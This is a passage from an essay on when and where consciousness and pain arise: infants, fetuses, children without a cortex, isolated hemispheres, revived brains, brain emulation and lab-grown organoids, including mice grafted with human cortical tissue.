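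Frohlich and Bayne describe a similar delay in attention. Adults often miss the second of two pictures shown in quick succession because they are still processing the first. In one version of this experiment, the gap in attention lasts 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 in five-month-olds. Babies of that age also consistently combine what they see and hear in speech. When a speaker's lips form "ga" while a recording plays "ba", adults often hear "da", and babies respond as if they do too. Adults don't experience this illusion if researchers stop them from consciously seeing the lips.

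Frohlich and Bayne think several such signs appearing together are better evidence than any one alone. They conclude that consciousness is probably present by five months, if not earlier. But the date depends partly on which signs they include. Taylor and Bremner, in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, like the general approach but note that other signs point to a later start.

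The absence of a sign of consciousness is particularly hard to interpret in a baby, who might be conscious without yet having the skill that a test requires. Even the late brain response may reflect using an experience more than having it. In later experiments, a similar response largely disappeared when adults saw a picture clearly but had no task to do with it. So a weak response in a five-month-old is poor evidence that the baby saw nothing.

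### The dispute about fetal pain

In the 1980s, surgeons still often operated on babies without anaesthetic. Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020), in *Reconsidering fetal pain*, trace this to the assumption that a newborn's nervous system was too undeveloped for pain. Clinical trials then found that anaesthesia and painkillers were safe for newborns and improved their recovery, so surgeons changed their practice without first having to settle whether newborns were conscious. Better recovery doesn't prove that the babies had felt pain, because the body can have a harmful stress reaction without any feeling.

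Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist who supports abortion rights, wrote in 2006 that "foetuses cannot experience pain", according to The Christian Institute's *Unborn babies may feel pain from 12 weeks, says pro-abortion researcher*. He thought that pain depends on concepts that children learn by interacting with other people after birth. By 2020 he had changed his mind. His co-author John Bockmann disagrees with him about the morality of abortion.

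Their argument has three main steps:

1. Recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that pain requires the cortex.
2. Working connections from the thalamus reach the subplate well before week 24, and might support some experience there.
3. A fetus could feel pain without being able to reflect on it or know that it was in pain.

They conclude that neuroscience can't definitively rule out fetal pain before week 24, and they think some immediate, unreflective pain may be possible from about week 12.

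The third step is convincing. Someone waking from an operation may be in agony before remembering where they are or what has happened. The second step is much weaker, because signals reaching the subplate show only that a route exists for information about an injury. Evidence for the first step comes partly from patients who still feel pain after damage to cortical areas that normally respond to it. Those patients still have most of their cortex, though, so children born without a cortex are a better test.

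Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists disagrees with Derbyshire and Bockmann about the early weeks. It concluded in a 2022 evidence review that a fetus is unlikely to be able to feel pain before week 28. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists states more firmly that a fetus cannot feel pain until at least week 24 or 25. Both bodies give great weight to the late development of connections to the cortex.

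Frohlich and Bayne offer another reason to doubt early pain. When doctors inject anaesthetic around a young infant's spinal cord, blocking signals from much of the body, the infant's brain enters a sleep-like state. If a young brain needs incoming signals to stay conscious, a second-trimester cortex that doesn't yet receive them probably can't be conscious. This is good evidence against experience in the cortex at that age, but it doesn't rule out feeling in the brainstem.

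Some researchers have argued that even a late fetus is never awake, because chemicals in the womb sedate it. The idea comes largely from animal research by David Mellor and colleagues. *The fetal pain paradox* replies that these chemicals have an anaesthetic effect only when researchers inject large doses, and that human fetuses respond to outside stimuli. That weakens the case for constant sedation, though a fetus might respond without being awake.

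The British College's position is closer to Derbyshire and Bockmann's than the public argument suggests. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of pain at week 20 can agree that pain is unlikely and that nobody can rule it out. Whether that chance should affect medical practice is a separate question. In 2020 Derbyshire and Bockmann suggested that a humane approach to abortion might take fetal pain into account. Derbyshire later concluded, in *What we can say about fetal pain*, that our understanding of fetal pain gives no reason to change abortion procedures or fetal surgery.

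Doctors can decide to give a fetus pain relief during surgery without settling whether it feels pain. In 2021 American anaesthetists and fetal surgeons recommended pain relief for the fetus in all invasive procedures. One of their reasons was that the body's reaction to injury can be harmful even if the fetus feels no pain.

### Could feeling begin gradually?

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked 247 people at two conferences when consciousness first develops. The most popular answer, chosen by 44 per cent, was before birth but around or after week 24. Another 13 per cent chose an earlier date, 10 per cent chose birth and 19 per cent chose a date after birth. Three-quarters said that newborns are typically conscious. These percentages may not reflect the field as a whole, because one of the conferences was about infant consciousness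 and only about a fifth of those registered for the two events replied.

The survey had no specific answer option for people who think there is no first moment of consciousness. We can easily imagine a fetus being conscious for a few seconds a day at first and for hours later on, or having one dim sensation before it has many vivid ones. These beginnings are gradual, but at any given moment the fetus would still be definitely conscious or definitely not. It is more controversial to claim that a fetus could be a borderline case, neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

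The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, nearly all of which form over roughly four months, at an average of about 90,000 a minute. It is hard to believe that a fetus felt nothing until one more neuron or synapse formed. The woman's operation raised the same difficulty, because a sudden loss of pain would have depended on a single chip, but here the brain is being built up.

*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that borderline cases of consciousness must exist. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line somewhere, or there are borderline cases. Most people reject the first two options. Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. For example, a global workspace can make information available to more or fewer processes, and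 the theory doesn't specify exactly how many are enough for consciousness.

Someone who draws a sharp line between unconscious and conscious brains could compare the start of consciousness to water freezing, but water takes time to freeze, and a small piece of it passes through intermediate stages. Freezing also changes many properties together, whereas the signs of consciousness in a fetus seem to appear weeks apart. They could reply that consciousness switches on while little else changes, but then it would seem to make almost no difference to what the brain does.

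Alternatively, the first experience might be tiny, such as a single grey dot. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning one penny, which is definitely different from owning nothing but makes little practical difference. However, it is hard to find a brain that simple. A fetus that can tell its mother's voice from a stranger's already has complex hearing, so if it experiences sound at all, it seems odd that it would experience only the equivalent of a dot.

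Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon argue that we can't make sense of borderline experience. If there is anything it's like to be in a state, however faint or confused, that state is already an experience, and otherwise it isn't one. We can picture a man with slightly too much hair to be definitely bald, but when we try to picture a borderline experience, we picture either a dim experience or none.

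Antony adds that to understand a vague word properly, we should be able to imagine a series running from clear cases through borderline ones to clear non-cases. We can do this for baldness by adding hairs one at a time, but he thinks there is nothing suitable to add for consciousness. Adding brain cells doesn't work, because we can't work out from our ordinary idea of consciousness how many cells it takes, or even that it depends on cells. Simon similarly asks for a description that would let any competent speaker recognise a borderline case. A description of someone falling asleep isn't enough, because it is compatible with a sharp cut-off that the sleeper doesn't notice.

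Schwitzgebel answers that this demand is impossible to meet, because it would require saying what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. The argument is weakest where it moves from what we can imagine to what exists. For example, before people knew about viruses, they might have thought that nothing could be borderline alive.

Schwitzgebel's argument is most vulnerable in its assumption that consciousness must be vague because the brain processes it depends on are vague. This assumption is false under integrated information theory, in which phi, the measure of consciousness, can rise from exactly zero when a single connection closes a loop. A supporter of the theory can therefore accept that consciousness begins sharply, though only as a very faint experience in a very simple system. Schwitzgebel regards this as close to saying that everything is conscious,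 which many people will find harder to believe than a borderline case of consciousness.

His argument also doesn't establish how long the borderline period lasts. It could last ten weeks of pregnancy or only a fraction of a second, in which case people who say that consciousness begins at a moment are almost right.

Sentience could begin gradually even if Antony and Simon are right about experience. There might be a time when a fetus definitely hears sounds but nothing yet feels good or bad to it. Its dislike of a loud noise could then develop by small steps from a mere tendency to pull away, with no exact point at which the noise becomes unpleasant. Antony and Simon's argument gives us less reason to reject this, because we only have to imagine an experience that is not quite neutral and not quite unpleasant, and many people have had one.

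### One scale or several

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue against ranking states by how conscious they are. If they are right, we shouldn't describe newborns as conscious but less so than adults. Doctors often place coma, anaesthesia, drowsiness and full wakefulness on a single scale, which works only if any two states can be ranked. Someone in a vivid dream may see a whole city but be unable to reason about it. A brain-injured patient may be able to follow a simple instruction but be aware of little else. Neither is clearly more conscious than the other.

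Bayne, Hohwy and Owen propose describing such states along several dimensions. Some concern what a person can be conscious of, and others what the person can do with it, such as remember it or use it to choose an action. The three researchers don't claim that consciousness itself can be half present. "You're always either conscious or not conscious," Hohwy says in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016). One can therefore accept their dimensions and still reject Schwitzgebel's borderline cases.

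A practical weakness of their proposal is that there is no agreed method for choosing the dimensions. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, suggest five for comparing animals: the richness of perception, the richness of good and bad feelings, unity at one time, unity over time, and self-consciousness. The same five can describe a newborn.

A newborn's perception is uneven. Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness* explains that babies' vision is much less mature than their hearing, and that they are probably aware of fewer things at once than adults. But they can distinguish speech sounds from other languages that adults no longer can, so their perception is richer than ours in this respect.

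The unity of a newborn's experience is harder to judge. Some large networks are present at birth, but *Functional structure of local connections and differentiation of cerebral cortex areas* found that the newborn cortex is still mostly immature, with relatively strong local connections in the sensory areas. A newborn's sights and sounds might therefore be less closely joined than an adult's. Its experience may also be less connected over time, since even five-month-olds shift their attention slowly. Self-consciousness is probably absent at birth. Only about 13 per cent of the people Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed thought it develops by then.

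If borderline experience is possible, a newborn might also be definitely conscious of some things and borderline conscious of others. For instance, it could definitely feel hunger, while a faint voice across the room was neither definitely part of its experience nor definitely outside it.

None of this makes a newborn's pain milder. Sezgi Goksan and colleagues (2015) lightly poked the feet of ten newborns and ten adults in a brain scanner. Of the 20 brain regions that responded in the adults, 18 also responded in the babies. The two exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help judge how good or bad things are, so the babies may not have minded the poke in the way the adults did. But many regions that respond to pain also respond to other striking events, such as a loud noise, so the scans can't show whether the poke hurt or how much. A newborn also can't tell itself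 that the pain will soon stop, a thought that helps adults bear injections.

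## Brains missing their cortex, cut off from the body or revived after death

Derbyshire and Bockmann's case for early fetal pain would be much stronger if anyone could feel pain without a cortex. Children with hydranencephaly are close to a test case. Most of their cortex dies before birth, usually because its arteries become blocked, and fluid fills the space. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that the midbrain, thalamus and brainstem usually survive, and sometimes part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the cortex, does too.

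Most affected children die before birth, according to the clinical review *Hydranencephaly*. Those who survive often seem healthy at first, because they can suck, swallow and move their limbs. Seizures and movement problems soon follow. Many of the children die young, but with good care some live for decades.

### What people have seen in these children

Doctors have routinely classed children with hydranencephaly as being in a vegetative state, awake but aware of nothing. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) argued that doctors based this diagnosis on the missing cortex rather than on the children's behavior. He had joined an online group of parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their emails and saved about 1,200 that described the children. In 2004 he also spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video.

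The children he met smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when something upset them. A familiar adult could play with a child in a way that led from smiling to giggling to great excitement. The children responded differently to people they knew, and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some had apparently learned to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had examined four such children in 1999 and judged them all conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination. In 2014 Merker and Barb Aleman, who founded the parents' group, published a survey of caregivers that described similar behaviour.

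Animals can also do a lot without a cortex. A casual observer might not notice anything wrong with rats that have recovered from having their cortex removed. They groom, play, swim, climb and defend themselves. They can mate, and females that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups. Cats that lost it in infancy find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to use visual cues to choose the right arm of a maze.

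### Merker's theory of the upper brainstem

Merker's explanation of this behaviour starts with the decisions an animal has to make. It needs to know what is around it, which movements it could make and what its body needs most, and each of these affects the others. A thirsty rat that hears a cat has to weigh all three within a fraction of a second.

Merker thinks the upper brainstem brings them together. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, maps the surroundings in its upper layers and guides movements from its deeper ones. The periaqueductal grey next to it helps control defence and other urgent behaviour. Together with nearby structures, they produce a simplified model of the world with the body in it, centred on a single point of view. In people this point seems to lie behind the bridge of the nose. Merker thinks that to be conscious is to occupy that point, and that the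 cortex fills in the detail.

Merker's best example is breathing. You don't normally feel the level of carbon dioxide in your blood, because the brainstem adjusts your breathing automatically. But if the level climbs too high, you feel a desperate need for air. He thinks you feel it because you now have to do something about your surroundings, such as clear your throat or climb out of a pit full of gas. Such actions require very little intelligence, so on his view a creature could suffer terribly without being able to think about it.

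Some of his evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who drew on 750 operations for epilepsy. They removed large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake, and the patients never lost consciousness. But Penfield always left a lot of cortex in place, so the operations show only that people can stay conscious without any one of those pieces, not without the whole cortex.

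Penfield and Jasper also noticed that stimulating the cortex could set off every kind of seizure except absence seizures, in which someone stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on. They concluded that these lapses of consciousness start in the upper brainstem. Later research weakened that argument by showing that similar seizures in rats start in the cortex.

### Three reasons for doubt

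Hydranencephaly rarely destroys the whole cortex, so the surviving pieces might be producing any experience the children have. Merker replies that these pieces are often scarred or disconnected. He adds that the visual cortex is more likely to survive than the auditory cortex, yet the children usually hear better than they see. This is good evidence that their responses to sound don't depend on the auditory cortex, but it doesn't rule out that other remnants, perhaps near the midline at the front, help them to feel.

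The children who do the most impressive things, such as learning to switch on a favourite toy, may still have some working cortex. A girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926 certainly had none, because she had no brain tissue above the thalamus, and even her thalamus didn't work. Merker says that she smiled in a recognisably human way, but a smile is much weaker evidence of feeling than learning to switch on a toy.

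The behaviour may also be more automatic than it looks. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (Coenen, 2007) accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) adds that nothing these children or the rats do seems to require reflective consciousness. This is probably true but matters little here, since pain doesn't require reflection. Coenen's distinction is harder to answer, because patients in a vegetative state can also grimace and cry, and simple learning can occur without awareness.

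The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests testing whether these children's sleep has phases that differ as dreaming and non-dreaming sleep do. If it does, that would be some evidence that they have experiences. But circuits low in the brainstem switch dreaming sleep on and off, and cats show its outward signs even after surgeons remove everything above those circuits, so a child could pass the test without dreaming.

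Parents who have cared for a child for years will want a smile to mean something, and Merker kept fewer than one in twenty of the emails he read. But parents also see things that hurried doctors miss, especially as doctors mostly meet these children in medical emergencies. A fairer test would be to film a child's face while either a favourite tune or an unfamiliar one plays, then ask strangers to watch without sound and guess which tune was playing. If they could tell, that would show the parents weren't imagining the preference, but it wouldn't answer Coenen's objection.

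Merker also has to explain why adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state. He says the adult brainstem has come to rely on signals from the cortex, so losing them disrupts it. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because he can attribute any patient's unresponsiveness to a disrupted brainstem.

The children's behaviour makes it reasonable to treat them as able to feel pain. Merker reports that some parents surprised medical staff by asking for pain relief before an invasive procedure. The evidence less strongly supports his claim that the brainstem alone is enough.

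### Hemispheres cut off to stop seizures

Some people have the opposite condition, a large piece of cortex disconnected from the brainstem. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting a diseased hemisphere's connections to the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact, so it stays alive.

The connected hemisphere still supports a conscious person. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) lists one woman who had the operation at age ten and scored 102 on an IQ test, slightly above average. She can say what she feels, but she can't report on anything happening in her isolated hemisphere.

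In *Islands of awareness*, Seth describes an idea he developed with Tim Bayne and Marcello Massimini. An island of awareness is a stream of experience that can't be shaped by the senses or expressed through movement. The three researchers regard isolated hemispheres, whole brains outside the body and laboratory-grown brain tissue as possible examples.

Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, can come close to cutting a patient's brain off from the body. The paralysis can be so complete that the patient seems brain-dead, yet some patients later remember having been vividly conscious. An isolated hemisphere never reconnects, so it could never report any experiences it had, even forty years of nightmares.

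Brain scans of isolated hemispheres have given mixed results. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues studied two children in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020). A computer program trained to sort patients by brain activity matched the children's isolated hemispheres to minimally conscious people. Bauer and colleagues scanned 26 patients, eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In these hemispheres, the parts of the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember, still worked together, but the usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker.

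Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It persists in deep sleep and under anaesthetic, so finding it in a hemisphere is weak evidence that the hemisphere is conscious. The network may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt it in people who are having vivid experiences.

Recordings of electrical activity are more informative. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, compared recordings made in ten children before and after surgery. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. All ten were awake during the recordings, and the later recordings were made between about seven months and three years after the operation.

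The researchers measured how quickly the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. The relationship is roughly

power at frequency f = constant ÷ f^b

Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if b is 2 and to an eighth if b is 3. With a higher b, slow waves therefore carry a larger share of the power, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthetic.

After surgery, b rose in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, its activity fell between the middle and deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. The connected hemisphere still looked awake, although it had also lost its links to the other side. This suggests that the isolated cortex entered a sleep-like state because it had lost the signals from below the cortex that normally keep it awake.

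The slow waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus. Activity in the diseased cortex had also been slightly slow before surgery.

Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Slow waves alone do not rule out experience. In the studies they cite, people woken from sleep thought to be dreamless report dreaming in 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome can be wide awake despite strong slow waves. But these hemispheres seem to produce the particular kind of slow wave that precedes reports of no experience, so they are probably not having nightmares.

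These recordings don't help decide whether Merker is right. He would expect an isolated hemisphere to feel nothing because it has no brainstem, while someone who thinks experience takes place in the cortex can say the hemisphere is asleep. If doctors could wake it with drugs or electrical stimulation, they would disagree about whether it felt anything.

### Pig and human brains revived after death

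In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues restored some functions to the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. They connected each brain to BrainEx, a system of pumps that supplied it with oxygen and nutrients. Blood vessels began to work again, cells resumed metabolism, and some synapses became active. The effects lasted for hours, but the researchers found no coordinated activity across the brain.

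We can't conclude that the pig brains had lost the capacity for organised activity, because the artificial blood contained a drug that stops neurons from firing normally. In earlier experiments without such a drug, other researchers kept guinea pig brains alive outside the body at low temperatures, and signals still travelled through several synapses in a row. Bayne, Seth and Massimini suggest that if organised activity appeared in a repeat of the pig experiment at body temperature without the drug, we would immediately have to ask whether the brain was conscious.

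Vrselja now runs Bexorg, a company that uses the method on donated human brains to test medicines. *Science* reported on its work in May 2026. A reporter for Core Memory watched a technician spend half an hour inspecting a brain, repairing blood vessels and inserting tubes before attaching it to the machine. According to the student newspaper Felix (2026), the company slices each brain after 24 hours to study its cells. Watson's second-hand account, *Start-up belebt Gehirne von Verstorbenen wieder*, puts the total at more than 700 brains in five years.

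Bexorg gives the brains propofol, a common anaesthetic. According to Bleeding Edge Biology's *Brain Perfusion Drug Testing*, the company does this to prevent uncontrolled firing, which would use up energy and destroy the tissue, and to suppress organised electrical activity, without which, the company argues, no consciousness can arise.

The second reason is convincing as long as the drug keeps working. Surgical patients sometimes dream under propofol, so the drug alone doesn't guarantee unconsciousness, but their brains are still very active. Most theories predict no experience in a brain with no coordinated activity at all. Integrated information theory is an exception because it also counts silent neurons that could have fired, but a drug that stops them from firing should remove most of their contribution.

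We therefore can't tell from the brains' present lack of electrical activity what they could do. Whalen points out in The Debrief that a drug's tendency to cause seizures would go unnoticed in such a brain, so drug companies would have a reason to want some activity restored. Bexorg also hopes to keep brains going for two weeks instead of one day. If it tried to restore activity as well, the anaesthetic would no longer be enough to rule out waking, and someone would have to watch the recordings for signs of it.

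### The smallest part of a brain to copy

To decide which parts of the dying woman's brain to copy, an engineer first has to know whether the brainstem only switches experience on or helps produce it. Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out that if it only switches experience on, something else, such as an artificial signal, could in principle do so instead. If it helps produce experience, a copy needs to reproduce the brainstem's activity. Merker thinks the brainstem can produce experience even without the cortex.

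| View | Smallest copy that might feel | Cortex and thalamus with an artificial wake-up signal | Upper brainstem alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upper brainstem is enough | Upper brainstem | Probably feels nothing | Might feel |
| The brainstem only wakes the cortex | Cortex, thalamus and a wake-up signal | Might feel | Feels nothing |
| Experience needs both | Cortex, thalamus and upper brainstem | Feels nothing | Feels nothing |

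The table applies only if a computer can feel anything. On the cortical view, the smallest copy that could feel might not need the whole cortex, since people with one working hemisphere are clearly conscious.

If Merker is right, a copy that feels could be far smaller than a copy of a whole brain. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 690 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, less than one per cent of the total. The upper brainstem has only some of these. Checking all 690 million would still be impractical, but much less so than checking the whole brain. At three and a half hours of correction per neuron, it would take about 1.2 million people a year of full-time work, compared with 150 million for the whole brain.

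A copy of the woman's brainstem couldn't say that her back hurt, because it would lack the parts of the brain that handle speech. At best it might make a simulated face cry. It might not even do that, because her brainstem spent eighty years working with a cortex, unlike that of a child who lost the cortex before birth. By Merker's own account of adult brain damage, suddenly cutting it off from the cortex would disrupt it. Engineers might have to replace the missing signals, or let the simulated brainstem adapt, before it could feel anything.

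A copy of only the cortex and thalamus would lack signals from the brainstem, so an accurate one would probably settle into slow waves, as the isolated hemispheres did. Its engineers would see this as a fault and add simulated versions of the chemicals that keep a brain awake. If the brainstem contributes to feeling only by waking the cortex, this routine repair could make the copy start to feel.

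Leaving out the simulated body wouldn't reliably prevent this. Dreams and the memories of paralysed patients show that a developed brain can have rich experiences with almost no sensory input or movement. A company might also leave out the cortex, hoping to make a useful robot controller that can't suffer. On Merker's view, the controller would lose most of its intelligence but still have the part that feels pain.

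## Brain tissue grown in the laboratory and grafted into mice

Biologists can also grow brain tissue that, unlike the brains and hemispheres discussed so far, never belonged to anybody. A neural organoid is a small cluster of brain cells, grown from stem cells, that organises itself into some of the structures of a brain region.

To make a brain organoid, a technician reprograms a donor's skin cells into stem cells, which can turn into almost any kind of cell. The stem cells clump into a ball, and chemicals steer it towards becoming a particular brain region, such as the cortex. The ball forms structures like the tube from which an embryo's brain develops, and these produce many types of neuron. The results can be fairly consistent, even though nobody puts the neurons in place. *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms for exposure-aware assessment* cites a study of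 21 organoids modelled on part of the forebrain, 95 per cent of which produced very similar sets of cell types.

The largest organoids have one or two million neurons and are about the size of a black peppercorn, according to The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*. They can't grow much bigger because they have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface. Some have survived for nearly two years or longer. Organoids don't reproduce the cortex's full layered structure, and they have no eyes, ears, muscles or body.

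A biologist could grow an organoid from the dying woman's skin. It would carry her genes but none of her memories, because no cell in it was ever part of her brain. It would have the living material that her emulation would lack, including the ion channels and receptors that the engineers had to guess, but very little of her brain's organisation, which the emulation would have.

An organoid would tell us much about whether living neurons are enough for sentience only if we learned that it could feel. If we somehow learned that one was in pain, functionalists would have to find some pain-producing organisation in a piece of tissue the size of a peppercorn. If we learned that it felt nothing, biological naturalists could easily accept this, since a patient under anaesthetic also has living neurons and feels nothing. Seth's version of their view gives a reason to expect this result, because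 an organoid has no body to regulate. Integrated information theory is more favourable to organoid sentience, because an organoid's neurons act on one another in loops.

### Pong, Braille and chilli

The best-known experiment in this field used flat sheets of neurons, not organoids. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Electrical pulses at different places on the chip represented the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The electrodes delivered a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random pulses when it missed.

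In 20-minute sessions, the cultures kept the ball in play a little longer after the first five minutes than during them. F-News' *Biocomputer aus Menschenhirn* (2026) notes that they did better than a system without feedback but far worse than human players. Kagan and colleagues explained the improvement with the theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable. This explanation does not require the random pulses to feel unpleasant.

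Like Birch, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected to the team's claim that these neurons showed sentience. They argued in 2023, in the journal that had published the study, that the experiment didn't support such language, and Kagan and colleagues defended their choice of words. The critics were right, because the experiment provided no evidence that the neurons felt anything. If "sentience" means only an adaptive response, finding it in a dish gives us no reason to worry about pain.

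In October 2026, researchers at the University of Bristol connected organoids to a touch sensor. Hi-News.ru's *Выращенный в лаборатории мозг читает Брайль и управляет роботом-собакой* describes how the sensor slid over Braille letters and a computer turned its readings into electrical pulses. The organoids, each about a millimetre across, reacted to the pulses, and an algorithm used their activity to identify the letter. The algorithm was right 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent with three, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing among 26 letters.

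The algorithm did the recognising, and the researchers hadn't taught the organoids the alphabet. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka did something similar with a bucket of water. They turned recordings of the spoken words "zero" and "one" into ripples, and a simple program used the pattern on the surface to tell the words apart. The organoids' performance is therefore no more evidence of feeling than the ripples were.

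Hi-News.ru describes another experiment, by Honda and Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, that gives better evidence of learning. Living neurons used a simulated smell to steer a virtual creature towards a target. The researchers tried about 1,300 settings over more than 4,000 hours, and 12 of the settings produced consistent signs of learning. With so many attempts, luck could explain some of the successes, and the work hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

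Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford joined four organoids into a chain, called an assembloid, that models the route pain signals take to the brain. The organoids represented sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?* reports that the assembloid reacted to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. When the team disabled a gene that people need in order to feel pain, the four parts stopped firing in sync.

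The bioethicist Alta Charo says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain. She is very probably right. The network models how signals of an injury travel up to the brain, which belongs mainly to the sensory side of pain, and nobody has shown that it contains anything that would make those signals feel awful. But researchers build such models partly to find better painkillers, which gives them a reason to add the missing parts. As an assembloid reproduces more of human pain, it will become more useful, and the possibility that it feels pain will become harder to dismiss.

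### Why most researchers think organoids feel nothing

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss organoids. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) concludes that current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. They lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that consciousness in mammals seems to need, and they don't sense or act on an outside world unless they are transplanted. In Braingeneers' *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2025), the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik also says that current technology is far from producing real consciousness.

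James Croxford and Tim Bayne argue more generally in *The case against organoid consciousness* (2024) that any adequate theory must make consciousness depend on having a body and on representing things. Activity in your visual cortex can represent a face because it is reliably connected to faces and to what you do when you see one. Activity in an organoid that has never had senses or muscles has no such connection to anything, so it is hard to see what the organoid could be conscious of.

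Dreams and complete paralysis don't refute this argument, because the brains of dreamers and paralysed patients developed in working bodies. No one knows of a conscious brain that never had a body, although no one would recognise one if it existed. Ginsburg and Jablonka's idea of experience without content, like static on a television screen, is a bigger problem for the argument. If such experience is possible, an organoid could have it without representing anything. It would be harder for such an experience to be bad, but perhaps not impossible, since some people feel dread about nothing in particular.

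In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues argue that the field has been too quick to dismiss the possibility that organoids could become conscious. They describe three common grounds for dismissal: organoids are too simple, they have no body or surroundings, and most neuroscientists agree that they won't become conscious soon. Simplicity and the lack of a body are good reasons to doubt that today's organoids feel anything, but researchers are working to change both. Agreement among neuroscientists is weaker evidence because none of them has a way to check whether an organoid is conscious.

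The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Croxford and Bayne's argument covers only organoids without bodies, and they accept that some other kinds may call for caution. Wood and colleagues can call dismissal premature without claiming that any organoid is conscious. A few people do make that claim. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the biologist Alysson Muotri believes that organoids may already be conscious in "their own way".

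The largest organoids have as many neurons as a bee, which people often cite as a reason to worry about them. On its own, this is weak evidence that organoids feel anything. A bee's neurons connect to eyes, antennae and wings, and evolution shaped their wiring over hundreds of millions of years. We suspect that bees feel something because they weigh heat against sugar and tend their injuries, and an organoid does neither. But small size could quickly stop being a reason for confidence that organoids feel nothing. The law professor Henry Greely imagines joining 20 organoids into an assembloid about the size of a mouse brain. If each had two million neurons, the assembloid would have 40 million, more than half as many as a mouse.

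### Mice with human tissue in place of a cortex

Transplantation gives an organoid a body. In 2022 Pașca's team put human organoids into newborn rats, where they grew larger and formed better connections than they did in dishes, though the rats' own cells still limited them. According to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*, human neurons in a rodent develop about 20 times more slowly than the rodent's own. By the time the human neurons are ready to form connections, the rodent's neurons have taken most of the available sites, and the fatty insulation around the rodent's nerve fibres is hard to grow through.

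In a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues solved this problem by engineering mice to make room for the human tissue. The mice develop only 2 per cent of the normal cortex and lack most of the hippocampus. They are missing about half of the brain's usual tissue, but the deeper structures remain. Within a few days of the mice's birth, the researchers injected about four human cortical organoids into the empty space. The tissue took hold about 90 per cent of the time.

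About three months later, human tissue made up more than 90 per cent of the cortical tissue in these mice by volume, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*. Some fibres from the human tissue reached as far as the spinal cord in the neck. The tissue contained many of the cell types found in a human cortex, including von Economo neurons, a rare type that nobody had grown before. But it didn't form the usual layers.

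The researchers compared the grafted mice with ordinary mice and with mice that lacked the same tissue but received no graft.

| | Ordinary mice | Most of the cortex missing, no graft | Most of the cortex missing, human graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Normal | Broadly normal, with subtle problems | Broadly normal, with subtle problems |
| Pulling away from heat or touch | Similar | Similar | Similar |
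| Overall pattern of spontaneous behaviour | Normal | Furthest from normal | In between |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | More than the grafted mice | More than the grafted mice | Least |

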